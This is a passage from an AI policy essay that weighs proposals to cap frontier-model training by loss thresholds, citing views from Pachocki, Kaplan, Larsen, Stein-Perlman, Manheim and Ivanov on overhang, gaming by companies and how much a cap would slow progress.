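The capability score would reflect gains from reinforcement learning, but it covers only the abilities that benchmarks test. The speed-up of AI research is the least settled of the three. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about whether AI caused the acceleration in Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) nevertheless argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores.

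Headlines overstate the disagreement between Kaplan and Pachocki. Pachocki asked for limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan supports sharing loss data and considers loss a far better measure of ability than total training compute. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations, far below outside estimates. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at that figure, so most of these models would have fallen below it. Their losses would have reflected the better methods that made such small runs sufficient.

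The disagreement is over whether loss should be the main basis for a limit. Kaplan's auditors would also make a limit on loss more workable, because they could check how a company produced its loss figure. Developers could adopt both. They can also pause without an agreed metric, as Anthropic did in late November when it delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI improving itself.

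### Is a leaky cap worth having?

Larsen and colleagues assess a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down.

Their main reservation, besides gaming and post-training, is overhang. Research would continue under the cap, and companies would accumulate better training methods that they were not allowed to use fully. If those methods would have lowered the loss by 0.05 in a year, the first new model after a year at the cap could have a loss 0.05 lower, and the people monitoring it would have no experience with models in between. A developer outside the agreement could also get the unused methods through theft or a leak.

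Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI builds up an overhang of some kind. If companies move chips away from AI research, they can move them back. If they must wait before using a new model, finished models pile up. An overhang makes a cap harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the earlier delay did good. Pachocki's successive limits could reduce the problem, since lowering the limit by 0.01 at a time would let developers use the built-up progress gradually. Larsen and colleagues would support the rule much more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

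Zach Stein-Perlman is more hostile. In a comment on Manheim's post, he argues that the aim should be to slow research, not to restrict the creation of capable models. He would rather cap compute or make companies wait before deploying new models. This is compatible with Kaplan's low opinion of compute as a measure of a model's ability, because Stein-Perlman wants to ration compute only to slow research. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which is a problem for any limit that ends at a milestone. Manheim agrees that limiting pretraining alone is insufficient and would begin by halting all training until there are agreed rules.

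Ivanov estimates that a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, if the results for open models carry over to the leading companies. As a rough illustration, a gain of 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes nine months at the open frontier's usual rate. It would take about 17 months at 52% of that rate, and between 12 and 26 months across Ivanov's range of 35% to 75%.

So a cap might add about eight months to that stretch of progress, or perhaps only three, and even less if companies moved their pretraining effort to post-training. Ivanov doesn't think this is a reason to reject the idea, since halving the pace is better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount. Whether eight months is enough depends on how long it takes to build a replacement for chain-of-thought monitors, and nobody has published a credible estimate of that.
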